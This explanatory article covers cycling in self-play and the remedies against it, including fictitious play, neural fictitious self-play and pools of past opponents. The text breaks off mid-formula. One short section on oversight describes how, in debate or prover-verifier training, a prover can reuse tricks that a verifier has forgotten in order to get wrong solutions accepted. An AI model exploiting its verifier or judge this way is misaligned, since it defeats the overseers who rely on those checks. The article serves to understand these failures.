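# Training against past opponents to stop cycling in adversarial self-play

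## Why does self-play go in circles?

Self-play trains AI models by having them play against copies of themselves or against each other. It needs no human games, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, so practice never becomes too easy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit it with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. They also count training against older versions of a model as self-play. The narrower sense matters for cycling. In it, each side always faces the other's current version, which Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, call naive self-play.

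In plain self-play, each side can keep adapting to the other's latest version, return to strategies it gave up long ago, and start losing to opponents it used to beat. This happens partly because of the structure of games and partly because of how neural networks learn.

### The basic terms, in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent. For example, paper is the best response to rock.

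Players can also randomise by using a mixture, which is a probability distribution over strategies from which they draw one at the start of each game. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper wins half its games and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25, so paper is again the best response, though it scores much less than against pure rock.

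A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time, so every reply has an average payoff of 0.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from that safety by the amount a worst-case opponent can win against it. Pure rock has an exploitability of 1, the lopsided mixture described above has 0.25, and the even mixture has 0. Many games give the two players different roles, so *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) has the worst-case opponent play half its games in each role and averages the results. This average is half the duality gap, another common measure, which adds up what the two players could gain by switching to best responses.

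### The loop

Now let a learner train by self-play, and let every update be an exact best response to the current opponent. It starts with rock.

| Version | Plays | Against the last version | Against the version before that | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | paper | wins | – | 1 |
| 3 | scissors | wins | loses | 1 |
| 4 | rock | wins | loses | 1 |
| 5 | paper | wins | loses | 1 |

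Version 4 in the table is the same as version 1, so the cycle could repeat forever. Exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible value, throughout. But each version beats the one before it, so anyone who tracks only that result will mistake the cycle for steady progress.

Neural networks also cycle in self-play. Hernandez and colleagues trained one with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which players remember the last three rounds. They saved 100 copies of the network over the course of training, called checkpoints, and played them all against each other. Under naive self-play, checkpoints beat their immediate predecessors but alternated between losing to and beating older ones. These results come from a single training run, which Hernandez and colleagues describe as representative of many.

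### Skill and cycles

Few games are as bad as rock-paper-scissors. A strong chess player beats a middling one, the middling one beats a beginner, and the strong player beats the beginner as well. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, made the difference precise. Write φ(v, w) for the result when agent v plays agent w, for example v's probability of winning minus one half. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f such that

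φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

A game is cyclic if, for every agent v, the average of φ(v, w) over all possible opponents w is zero. Each agent's losses to some opponents cancel out its wins against others, so no agent is better than any other overall.

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game (one in which both players choose from the same set of agents) is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. An agent's rating is its average result against all the agents, and the differences between ratings form the transitive game. Subtracting those differences from the actual results leaves the cyclic game.

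*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives win rates for three Go programs that beat each other in a cycle. Two are variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network, and the third is a rival program, Zen. The value variant beat the policy variant in 70% of games, the policy variant beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value variant in 60%. If each program is counted as drawing against itself, the policy variant has the highest average win rate, 0.100 above an even score of 0.5, followed by the value variant (0.033 above) and Zen (0.133 below).

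| Match | Win rate minus ½ | Rating difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant v. policy variant | +0.200 | −0.067 | +0.267 |
| Policy variant v. Zen | +0.500 | +0.233 | +0.267 |
| Zen v. value variant | +0.100 | −0.167 | +0.267 |

In two of the three matches, the ratings predict the wrong winner. Rating differences cancel around any closed loop, so these programs' total advantage around the loop comes entirely from the cyclic part. The split between ratings and the cyclic part also depends on which programs are in the population. A rating is an average over opponents, so adding ten copies of Zen would change the ratings.

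In a transitive game, self-play cannot loop. If a new version beats the last one, it must have a higher rating, so it also beats everything the last one beat. Any training partner would work in principle, because the strategy v that maximises the rating difference f(v) − f(w) is the same for every partner w, but an evenly matched partner is better in practice. Under chess's Elo rating system, the probability of winning levels off when players are far apart in rating, and a learner that wins nearly every game gets almost no signal about how to improve. Self-play provides an evenly matched opponent at every stage.

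The same reasoning holds when the cyclic part is small. If it never exceeds 0.05 on the scale above, any new version that beats the last in more than 55% of games must have a higher rating. The reasoning fails when the cyclic part is large enough to produce the winning margin by itself.

Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game as an example of a purely cyclic game. Each strategy is a point in a disc, here of radius 1, and when v = (v₁, v₂) meets w = (w₁, w₂), v scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. This score is the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. A point therefore beats everything less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to everything less than half a turn behind. Its wins and losses cancel over the whole disc. Three points spaced evenly around the edge play rock-paper-scissors, while the centre ties with every point and is the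 equilibrium. A point at distance r from the centre has exploitability r.

An exact best responder in this game jumps to the rim, a quarter-turn clockwise from the last version, and returns to where it began after four jumps. Neural networks learn in small steps instead. The direction of fastest improvement against the learner's own current position is always at right angles to the line from the centre, so each step takes it slightly further out. A learner that moves a tenth of its distance from the centre at each step comes full circle in about 63 steps and ends up some 37% further out. It spirals away from the equilibrium and becomes more exploitable until it reaches the rim. Rudolph and colleagues write that policy gradient methods (the family that includes PPO) generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in naive self-play, but they also argue that careful tuning makes these methods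 competitive with the alternatives.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares the structure of games people play to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles at that skill level. Cycles are most common at middling skill and become rarer towards the best play. The paper's analysis of nine games fits this shape. The paper also proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose according to a table fixed in advance. Nobody trying to win would play like that, so the length of this cycle is a poor guide to how often training runs into one.

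Checkpoints from training are better evidence. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, found non-transitive results among the checkpoints of a learner based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that loops of three or more networks were easy to find among those trained on a 7×7 board. In both games, players take turns and see the whole board, so cycling does not require hidden information or simultaneous moves. Cycling also does not always stop progress. The SAI paper notes that in Leela Zero, an open project on the full-size board, ratings measured only against the previous best network were somewhat inflated, but tests against fixed opponents confirmed that the networks were getting stronger.

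### Cycling and forgetting

A model may lose to an opponent it once beat because of strategic cycling or because of forgetting. Strategic cycling is caused by the game itself, so it happens even to the best responder in the table above, which has no network or memory to damage. Forgetting happens when further training overwrites the network weights that held an old ability.

Agents can forget earlier skills even when they have no opponent. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned four parking tasks in sequence, with 500,000 training steps on each. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from fresh experience, showed signs of forgetting after the task changed. Those trained with soft actor-critic, which also learns from a buffer of stored experience, kept their earlier skill as long as the buffer held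 enough samples of the old task.

To tell whether the game forced a loss, we can ask whether any single strategy could beat all the opponents in question. In rock-paper-scissors, no strategy can beat rock, paper and scissors, because the scores of any mixture against the three always add up to zero. A strategy that beats one of them must therefore lose to another. If a strategy that beats all the opponents does exist and the model has the capacity to learn it, the game did not force the loss.

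The test helps classify a case described in *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026), in which two agents trained against each other in a small tile-painting game. Between episodes 8,000 and 12,000 of one run, an agent's win rate against a random player fell from 73.5% to 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, so the usual monitoring did not reveal the decline. The end state cannot be a Nash equilibrium between two over-specialised policies, as Singh calls it, because the game is symmetric and zero-sum, and an equilibrium strategy would at least break even against any opponent. An agent can also beat a random player while playing well in general, so the decline looks much more like forgetting than like a cycle.

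Self-play can make an agent forget how to handle a wide variety of opponents, because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its last version. OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this "strategy collapse".

Researchers often conflate the two failures. Hernandez and colleagues write of "cyclic catastrophic forgetting", and Nolfi and Pagliuca, in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, describe endless cycles in which agents discover and forget. Sometimes the evidence doesn't show which failure occurred. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) reports on wind-farm controllers trained in an arms race with adversaries that corrupt their sensor readings. One controller, from the ninth iteration, could no longer run the farm properly with clean sensors. The paper calls this catastrophic forgetting, which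 may be right, but a controller that has learned to discount its sensor readings might do worse with accurate ones even if it had forgotten nothing.

### What a record of past opponents could do

One reason self-play goes in circles is that the model forgets defences it learned earlier. Suppose it faces opponent A, which relies on one trick, and later opponent B, which relies on another. A model that can counter both tricks scores +1 against each opponent. A model that can counter only B's trick scores +1 against B and −1 against A. While training uses only B, the two models earn the same reward, so nothing prevents an update from overwriting the defence against A. If each game instead draws A or B with equal probability, the first model averages +1 and the second 0, so training favours keeping the older defence.

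The record of past opponents counters cycling in a different way. Suppose it holds equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors. Every strategy then averages 0 against it, so the learner gains nothing by moving to the next step of the loop. Each entry is as exploitable as before, but a player who draws a move at random from the record is playing the equilibrium mixture. If half the record is rock, the player is instead playing the lopsided mixture from earlier, which has an exploitability of 0.25. The oldest procedure built on this idea is fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far.

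In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote and revised small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer in a game called Core War. Each round's new program had to beat all the previous champions. Programs evolved against a single opponent were brittle, each defeating only about 28% of a set of human-written programs, but over many rounds the champions became more general. Finished programs have no network weights to overwrite, so protection against forgetting cannot explain the gain. The study compared these champions with programs from a single round of evolution, not with a chain of programs that each faced only the latest champion, so it doesn't show how much cycling was prevented by keeping the past champions as opponents.

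Cycling matters for AI oversight because some proposals for supervising models stronger than their supervisors are two-player games. In debate, models argue against each other before a judge whose verdict sets their rewards. In prover-verifier training, a prover writes a solution meant to convince a verifier, which judges whether the solution is correct. A verifier that trains only against the current prover can lose its ability to detect a trick the prover stopped using fifty rounds ago, and the prover can then start using it again.

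Unlike a rock-paper-scissors player, a verifier can in principle counter every trick at once, by correctly checking every step. A weaker verifier that relies on surface cues may not. If it learns to reject long solutions, it may become easier to fool with short ones, and training the two models against each other can cycle between these weaknesses.

The mathematics of skill and cycles also needs some adjustment for provers and verifiers, because Balduzzi and colleagues assume that both players choose from the same set of agents, while provers and verifiers do different jobs. Czarnecki and colleagues handle a milder form of this problem, the difference between moving first and moving second, by having each competitor play both roles. The equivalent competitor here would be a prover paired with a verifier.

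## How does training against an opponent's whole past stop the cycling?

In fictitious play, each player responds to the opponent's whole history, so the opponent's latest strategy has only a small influence on the reply. George W. Brown described the procedure in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1951, as Berger recounts in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (2005). Brown wanted to calculate the value of a zero-sum game, which is the average payoff when both sides play an equilibrium. The two players can have different sets of strategies, so the procedure also fits a prover and a verifier.

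### The algorithm

Picture the game as a table of payoffs, A. The row player picks row i, the column player picks column j, and the column player pays the row player the amount Aᵢⱼ. Two count vectors, x for the row player and y for the column player, record how often each player has chosen each strategy. Both players choose their first move freely. In every later round:

1. The row player adds up what each row would have earned against all the column player's past moves, which for row i is (Ay)ᵢ, and picks the row with the highest score.
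2. The column player adds up what each column would have cost against all the row player's past moves, which for column j is (xA)ⱼ, and picks the column with the lowest score.
3. Both players add one to the count of the strategy they just picked.

Dividing the counts by the number of rounds, t, gives each player's average strategy, which is a mixture. The division does not change which score is highest, so the row with the best total is also the best response to the column player's average. The procedure outputs the pair of averages.

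Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, write the same update as a running average:

new average = t/(t + 1) × old average + 1/(t + 1) × latest best response

Naive self-play puts all the weight on the latest best response. In fictitious play, the latest response has a weight of 1/2 in round 2 and 1/100 in round 100, so the average strategy each player responds to changes less and less.

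The duality gap of the averages comes straight from the scores:

gap = (highest row score − lowest column score) / t

The first term, divided by t, is the most that any row can win against the column player's average. The second, also divided by t, is the least that the row player's average can earn. The value of the game lies between them, so anyone running the procedure can stop at any time and know how accurate the answer is. The lecture notes *Approximating the Solution* work through a game in which each player has three strategies and the value is 0.5. The best bounds from the first 15 rounds are 0.385 and 0.5.

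Brown had the players move in turn, so that the second could take account of the first's newest move. In most later work, they move simultaneously, as in the example below.

### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Both players start with rock, and each keeps its current move when that move ties for the best score. The game is symmetric, so the players have identical scores and always make the same move. If r, p and s are the counts of rock, paper and scissors, rock's score is s − p, paper's is r − s and scissors' is p − r.

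After one round of rock, paper leads with a score of 1, and both players switch to it. Paper draws against itself, so its score stays at 1 while they play it, while scissors gains a point each round and rock loses one. Scissors starts at −1, so it ties with paper after two of these rounds and leads after three. The players then play scissors for 6 rounds, rock for 9 and paper for 12. Each row of the table shows the position at the end of a run.

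| Rounds | Rock, paper, scissors | Latest move | Highest score | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | rock | 1 (paper) | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | paper | 2 (scissors) | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1, 3, 6 | scissors | 3 (rock) | 0.60 |
| 19 | 10, 3, 6 | rock | 4 (paper) | 0.42 |
| 31 | 10, 15, 6 | paper | 5 (scissors) | 0.32 |
| 136 | 55, 36, 45 | rock | 10 (paper) | 0.15 |
| 14,851 | 5,050, 4,851, 4,950 | rock | 100 (paper) | 0.013 |

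When both players make the same moves in a symmetric game, the gap after t rounds is twice the highest score divided by t, as Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono show in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026). After 31 rounds, the scores are −9 for rock, 4 for paper and 5 for scissors, so the gap is 10/31, or about 0.32. The exploitability of the average is half that, about 0.16.

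The moves never stop cycling. Even in round 14,851 both players are playing pure rock, which is as exploitable as any strategy in naive self-play. But the cycle slows down, because after each switch the next move starts further behind and takes three rounds longer to become the best response to the opponent's history. The history grows much faster than these runs of a single move, so each run makes up a smaller share of it. The fifth run makes up 39% of the history at its end, while the hundredth lasts 297 rounds and makes up only 2%. Later runs therefore change the average very little, and after 14,851 rounds the shares are 34.0% rock, 32.7% paper and 33.3% scissors.

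The gap rises in some rounds. It is 0.27 after round 30, and one more round of paper puts scissors in the lead and raises the gap to 0.32. A different rule for ties would change the length of the runs, but the averages would still converge. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the players' cumulative losses in a family of games like this one. The bound holds under any tie-breaking rule, provided both players start alike.

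Fictitious play is useful for computing a strategy but works poorly against a real opponent, because its latest move stays exploitable. *Approximating the Solution* illustrates this with a game in which the row player earns √2 if both players choose their first strategy, 1 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. The game's value is about 0.59. If the column player always best-responds to the past, a row player who knows this can predict every move and earn about 1.17 a round, twice the value. The column player's long-run frequencies are optimal, but the order of moves is predictable. Drawing each move at random from the same frequencies would have held the row player to about 0.59 a round on average.

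### Why it works in every zero-sum game

Brown conjectured that the gap always shrinks to zero. Robinson proved this in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The theorem holds for any first moves and any way of breaking ties, whether the players move together or in turn.

The proof shows that the total gap, which is the duality gap multiplied by t, grows more slowly than t. It uses induction on the size of the payoff table, so it assumes that the theorem holds for every smaller table made by deleting rows or columns. Robinson divides the history into windows of w rounds each and calls a strategy eligible in a window if it is a best response at some moment during it.

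Suppose every strategy of both players is eligible in some window, so each has had the best score at some point in the last w rounds. If no payoff is larger than a in size, no score can change by more than a in a round. At the end of the window, every row score is therefore within 2aw of the best row score, and every column score is within 2aw of the best column score. The range of row scores and the range of column scores both contain the same number, which is t times what the row player's average strategy earns against the column player's average strategy. The total gap is therefore at most 4aw at the end of the window, however many rounds came before it.

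In any other window, at least one strategy is never a best response, so nobody plays it and the players are in effect playing a smaller game for those w rounds. By the induction assumption, the total gap grows by less than ½εw over the window, where ε is any small number chosen in advance and w is long enough for that ε. After t rounds, the total gap is therefore at most 4aw for the last window in which every strategy was eligible, plus ½εt for all the windows since. Dividing by t gives 4aw/t + ½ε, which is below ε once t is large. Since ε can be as small as we like, the duality gap goes to zero.

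The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors. From round 1,685 on, every run is longer than 100 rounds, so a window of 100 rounds never has more than two eligible moves. Within that window, the players face a game with only two moves, where one beats the other.

The theorem does not guarantee fast convergence, and Abernethy and colleagues constructed games in which convergence is extremely slow. It also assumes that the game is zero-sum and that each player can find an exact best response. Neither assumption is safe when training neural networks.

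### When the game is not zero-sum

Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gave a game with three strategies per player in which fictitious play never converges. *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games* (van Strien and Sparrow, 2011) describes one player as wanting to copy the other, who wants to stay one strategy ahead. If the strategies are rock, paper and scissors, the copier scores a point when the moves match, and the other player scores a point for playing the move that beats the copier's. Otherwise, neither scores. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time.

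Suppose both start with rock. The copier scores, so the leader eventually switches to paper and starts scoring. The copier follows to paper, the leader moves on to scissors, and they go through six pairs of moves in all before returning to rock against rock.

This also happens in rock-paper-scissors, but the runs grow much faster. Apart from small differences due to ties, each run is as long as the previous run plus the run three before it. The ratio between successive runs settles at about 1.466, so each full cycle of six runs takes about 9.9 times as long as the one before, and the latest run always makes up about 32% of the history. In the copier's average, the share of each move keeps swinging between about 13% and 59% instead of settling at a third.

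Shapley showed that fictitious play also fails in a class of games with similar payoffs, regardless of how players break ties or whether they take turns. He argued that it fails only in games that combine coordination and competition. In his example, the players compete over who gets the point but share an interest in avoiding results that give a point to nobody. One of them scores in every round of the chase, whereas at the equilibrium nobody scores in a third of rounds. Fictitious play does converge in zero-sum games and, as Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein note in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2013), in games where both players always receive the same payoff.

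Many training games lie between these extremes. For example, a prover may earn a reward whenever the verifier accepts its solution, while the verifier earns one for each correct verdict. Both gain when the verifier accepts a correct solution, but when it accepts a wrong one, the prover gains and the verifier misses its reward. The pair won't necessarily cycle, but Robinson's theorem no longer rules cycling out. A debate in which one side's win is the other's loss is still zero-sum.

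Robinson's theorem still applies to some games that are not zero-sum. Suppose a developer takes a zero-sum game and adds a penalty for long solutions that depends only on the prover's strategy. The payoffs no longer cancel, but adding the same amount to the verifier's payoff would make the game zero-sum again. The verifier cannot influence that amount, so its best responses would not change. Fictitious play therefore makes the same moves with or without this adjustment, and the theorem's conclusion holds in both cases. It may not hold if the added term depends on both players' strategies, as a bonus for a clear exchange would.

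Outside zero-sum games, a longer memory can even make the outcome worse. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, give examples of games in which players who want to coordinate fail to do so under fictitious play. Learning rules that eventually forget old moves and add a little randomness do better in the long run. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (1998) reports that, outside zero-sum games, fictitious play cannot in general converge through cycles to an equilibrium in which both players mix more than two strategies.

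### Averages that never settle

Even in a zero-sum game, the averages can keep moving forever while the gap goes to zero. This is possible when a game has many equilibria, because the averages can approach the whole set without settling on any member of it. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that in some games this happens under every tie-breaking rule. One example has two rows and three columns:

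| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | ¼ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | ¼ |

The column player always loses ¼ by choosing column 3, and their only equilibrium strategy is to choose it every time. The row player can choose row 1 with any probability from ¼ to ¾ in equilibrium, because within that range the column player would lose at least ¼ with either of the other columns.

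Suppose the row player is currently choosing row 1, and row 1 makes up between ¼ and ¾ of its past choices. The column player responds with column 3, which adds ¼ to the score of each row. The ranking of the rows does not change, so the row player keeps choosing row 1 until that row's share passes ¾. Column 2 then becomes the column player's best response, and a few rounds of it give row 2 the higher score. The row player now repeats row 2 until row 1's share drops below ¼, by which time the history is about three times as long as when the run of row 2 began.

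The swings therefore lengthen in proportion to the history, as they do in Shapley's game. Here they don't make the row player less safe, because every strategy between the two ends is an equilibrium strategy. They can still affect results against weak opponents. If an opponent mistakenly plays column 1 every time, a row player who stopped at one end earns 0.75 a game, and one who stopped at the other earns 0.25.

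Moon's theorem covers games in which a player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive volume and all of them use every action. It also requires that neither player has a strictly dominated action (one that some other strategy always does better than) and that the player's average starts outside the equilibrium region. Moon concludes that a player who ends training only when the average stops moving may train forever.

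Averages can also seem to be converging when they are not. Berger notes that if the averages do converge, their limit must be a Nash equilibrium. But an average over a million rounds changes very little in the next round, whether or not it is converging. In Shapley's game, it would barely change from one round to the next but would drift a long way over the following million. The duality gap is a better test in zero-sum games, though measuring it requires finding a best response to each player's average strategy.

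### From tables to neural networks

Fictitious play keeps a count for every strategy, which is impossible in a large game. A complete poker strategy specifies what to do with every hand after every sequence of bets, and the number of such strategies grows exponentially with the number of decisions. In *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) adapted the procedure to games like poker, in which players make several decisions and may not see everything. They replaced its two exact steps with reinforcement learning, which finds an approximate best response to the opponent's average behaviour, and supervised learning, which fits a model to the player's own average behaviour.

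Averaging strategies in such games takes some care. Suppose one poker strategy always raises and then always bluffs at its next decision, while another raises in one game out of ten and then never bluffs. A player who picks between them with a coin toss before each game reaches the second decision in 55% of games, and is following the first strategy in 50 of those 55. The mixture therefore bluffs 91% of the time at that point. Averaging the two strategies' bluffing rates would give 50%, which is the wrong answer. The correct average weights each strategy by how often its own choices lead to the situation:

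chance of action a in situation s = Σ (weight × chance of reaching s × chance of a at s) / Σ (weight × chance of reaching s)

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver avoid calculating these weights by learning from samples. If the player records situations and actions from actual games, strategies that reach a situation more often contribute more examples of it. A model trained to predict the recorded actions then learns the correct average.

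Heinrich and Silver (2016) put neural networks in both roles in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*. In their method, neural fictitious self-play, each player has two networks:

- The best-response network estimates how much reward each action will bring, using a standard reinforcement learning method called deep Q-learning. It learns from a buffer of recent games, since it has to beat the opponent's average as it stands now.
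- The average network learns to imitate the player's own past best responses. It trains on pairs of situations and actions from the games in which the player used the best-response network.

The second buffer uses reservoir sampling to represent the whole of training in limited space. It has room for N examples and fills up with the first N that arrive. After that, the nth example to arrive enters with probability N/n and replaces a stored example chosen at random. Each of the n examples seen so far then has the same probability, N/n, of being in the buffer.

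The earlier rock-paper-scissors example shows why even sampling matters. After 14,851 rounds, a buffer of the latest 100 moves would contain only rock, and a network imitating it would be as exploitable as a naive self-play agent. A reservoir of 100 moves would hold roughly 34 rocks, 33 papers and 33 scissors. The reservoir also helps prevent forgetting, because the average network keeps training on old behaviour alongside new. The best-response network may still forget how to beat old opponents, but it can relearn a defence whenever the opponent's average strategy makes it worthwhile.

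The method also needs a rule for which network each player uses in a game. If both always used their average networks, they would never generate new best-response behaviour to imitate, but if both always used their best-response networks, each would again be training against the other's latest strategy. Heinrich and Silver therefore have each player choose independently at the start of each game, using the best-response network with probability η (the mixing parameter) and the average network otherwise. With η = 0.1, both players use their average networks in 81% of games, exactly one does in 18%, and neither does in 1%.

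A learner trains mostly against the opponent's average strategy, with a small extra weight on the opponent's latest best response. Each update moves the average towards that best response, so the extra weight shifts training towards where the opponent's average is heading.

Robinson's proof can guide training with neural networks, but it no longer guarantees convergence. Leslie and Collins (2006), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, proved that fictitious play still converges in zero-sum games with approximate best responses, provided the errors shrink to zero. A neural network's errors are not guaranteed to do so. Heinrich and Silver nevertheless report that their method approached an equilibrium in a small poker game where ordinary reinforcement learning methods diverged. Markakis and Santorinaios note that fictitious self-play became one component of the system that reached Grandmaster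 level in the video game StarCraft.

### What training leaves behind

A developer can use the result in two ways. The first is to save every best response as a checkpoint and draw one at random at the start of each game. This plays the mixture exactly, but the developer has to store all the models. Every checkpoint also gets equal weight, so after 20 rounds of training, the first model would still play one game in 20, even though it may barely be able to play.

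Neural fictitious self-play takes the second approach and trains a single network to imitate the mixture. Running this network takes no more compute than running any other of its size, but how well it plays depends on how closely it imitates the mixture. It also needs access to its own earlier moves in the game. Suppose half the checkpoints open with one plan and half with another, and each sticks to its plan. Without that information, the network will sometimes open with one plan and continue with the other, which no checkpoint would do.

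In either case, the protection depends on choosing at random. Deploying only the final checkpoint means deploying a best response, which in rock-paper-scissors is a pure move. Always taking the average network's most probable action is just as damaging. After 14,851 rounds, a perfect imitation of the average would choose rock with a probability of 34.0%, slightly more than paper or scissors. Sampling from those probabilities gives an exploitability below 0.01, while always playing rock, the most likely action, gives an exploitability of 1.

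## Is it enough to keep old checkpoints and replay them?

Fictitious play leaves the developer with an average strategy to store or imitate. The developer can avoid this, and use fewer resources, by saving copies of the model during training, drawing some of its training opponents from this opponent pool, and deploying the latest version as usual. This can stop the model from forgetting how to beat old opponents, but it is less reliable against strategic cycling. The results depend heavily on which copies the model faces and how often.

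### The hall of fame

The idea comes from evolutionary computing, in which a program repeatedly copies and alters the best members of a population of candidate solutions. In the competitive version, two populations evolve against each other, and each candidate's score depends on how many current opponents it beats. The two populations can therefore cycle through the same strategies, as two neural networks can.

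In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame" to prevent this. The program saves the best candidate of every generation, and later generations play against a sample of these champions as well as their current opponents. A candidate that has lost an old skill then gets a lower score than one that has kept it.

Later researchers devised other remedies, not all of which choose opponents from an archive. Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four methods in a predator-prey game, including one that discards changes bringing only local progress. All four produced progress in the long run, but at very different rates.

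### Sampling from a window

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to compete at sumo wrestling and other physical games. When two agents trained only against each other's latest version, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen old versions worked much better.

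"Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition" tested how far back to sample opponents. At iteration v, the learner draws its opponent uniformly from the versions saved between iterations δv and v, where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the learner always plays the latest version, and at δ = 0 it can play any saved version.

For values of δ in between, the window moves forward as training continues, and a copy saved at iteration c drops out at iteration c/δ. A copy from iteration 1,000 is therefore gone after iteration 2,000 with δ = 0.5, or after iteration 1,250 with δ = 0.8.

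Bansal and colleagues trained sumo agents with four values of δ and had them play each other. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three. The remaining games were draws.

| δ | Training opponents | Humanoid: wins / losses | Ant: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | latest version only | 25% / 53% | 34% / 41% |
| 0.8 | latest fifth of the history | 40% / 40% | 36% / 42% |
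| 0.5 | latest half | 63% / 17% | 36% / 41% |
| 0.0 | whole history | 35% / 54% | 50% / 32% |

Training against the whole history worked best for the ant, but the humanoid did much better when it trained against only the latest half. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained humanoid cannot stand up and loses within a few steps, while an untrained ant in a small arena is still a good opponent. A humanoid that trains against its whole history therefore wastes some of its games. These results compare the agents with each other, but they don't measure how much a worst-case opponent could win against any of them.

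As Hernandez and colleagues point out, uniform sampling from the whole history also favours the oldest copies, because they have been in the pool the longest. Suppose a learner saves one copy and draws one opponent per round. After 500 rounds, it will have met the first copy about 6.8 times on average and the 250th about 0.7 times.

### When a narrow window lets old strategies win again

Hernandez and colleagues compared several ways of sampling opponents in the repeated rock-paper-scissors game where naive self-play had cycled. When opponents came from the whole training history, most checkpoints beat earlier ones and lost to later ones, as expected if training is making steady progress. When opponents came only from the latest half of the history, each checkpoint tended to beat the versions inside that window but lost to those just outside it.

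Hernandez and colleagues also tried to correct the bias towards old copies by choosing each copy with a probability inversely proportional to the square of its age. In a large pool, this gives the newest copy about 61% of the games, the next newest 15%, and all copies more than ten saves old about 6% in total. The cycling returned, and they suggest that the scheme may have over-corrected.

A calculation with exact best responses shows why a window can fail. If both players in the earlier example of fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors count only the latest half of the history, their window after 70 rounds contains 11 papers, 24 scissors and no rocks. Both are now playing scissors, which would lose to the rock they played up to round 30. The mixture in the window has an exploitability of 0.37, compared with 0.10 for the whole history in ordinary fictitious play after 70 rounds.

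More training does not fix this. The window grows, but the time the players take to switch moves grows at the same rate, so the window never holds a balanced mixture. Its exploitability keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 1/2, while the exploitability of the whole history falls towards zero.

Training against the whole history did not win every comparison. Hernandez and colleagues also compared training runs by letting each side play the best mixture of its own checkpoints against the other's. By this measure, naive self-play did as well as the other schemes or better, because it had quickly cycled through rock, paper and scissors, and a player with all three can mix them into an equilibrium strategy. The old checkpoints were therefore useful even though the learner had never trained against them, but only to a developer who would deploy a mixture. In a larger game, a cycle may visit only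 a few of the strategies that an equilibrium mixture needs.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI used past opponents on a much larger scale to train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions.

The system chose among the past versions by giving each one a quality score, qᵢ, and drawing it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. Every ten iterations, the current version joined the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. If a past version won a game, its score did not change. If it lost, its score fell:

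new qᵢ = old qᵢ − η/(N × pᵢ)

Here N is the number of past versions and η is a learning rate, set to 0.01. In a pool of 100 equally likely opponents, N × pᵢ is 1, so one loss lowers an opponent's score by 0.01 and makes the system about 1% less likely to draw it. For an opponent with a tenth of that probability, each loss lowers the score by 0.1.

The division by pᵢ corrects for how often the system draws each opponent. Opponent i comes up in a share pᵢ of the games against the pool. If the current version wins a share wᵢ of those, the average fall in the opponent's score per game against the pool is

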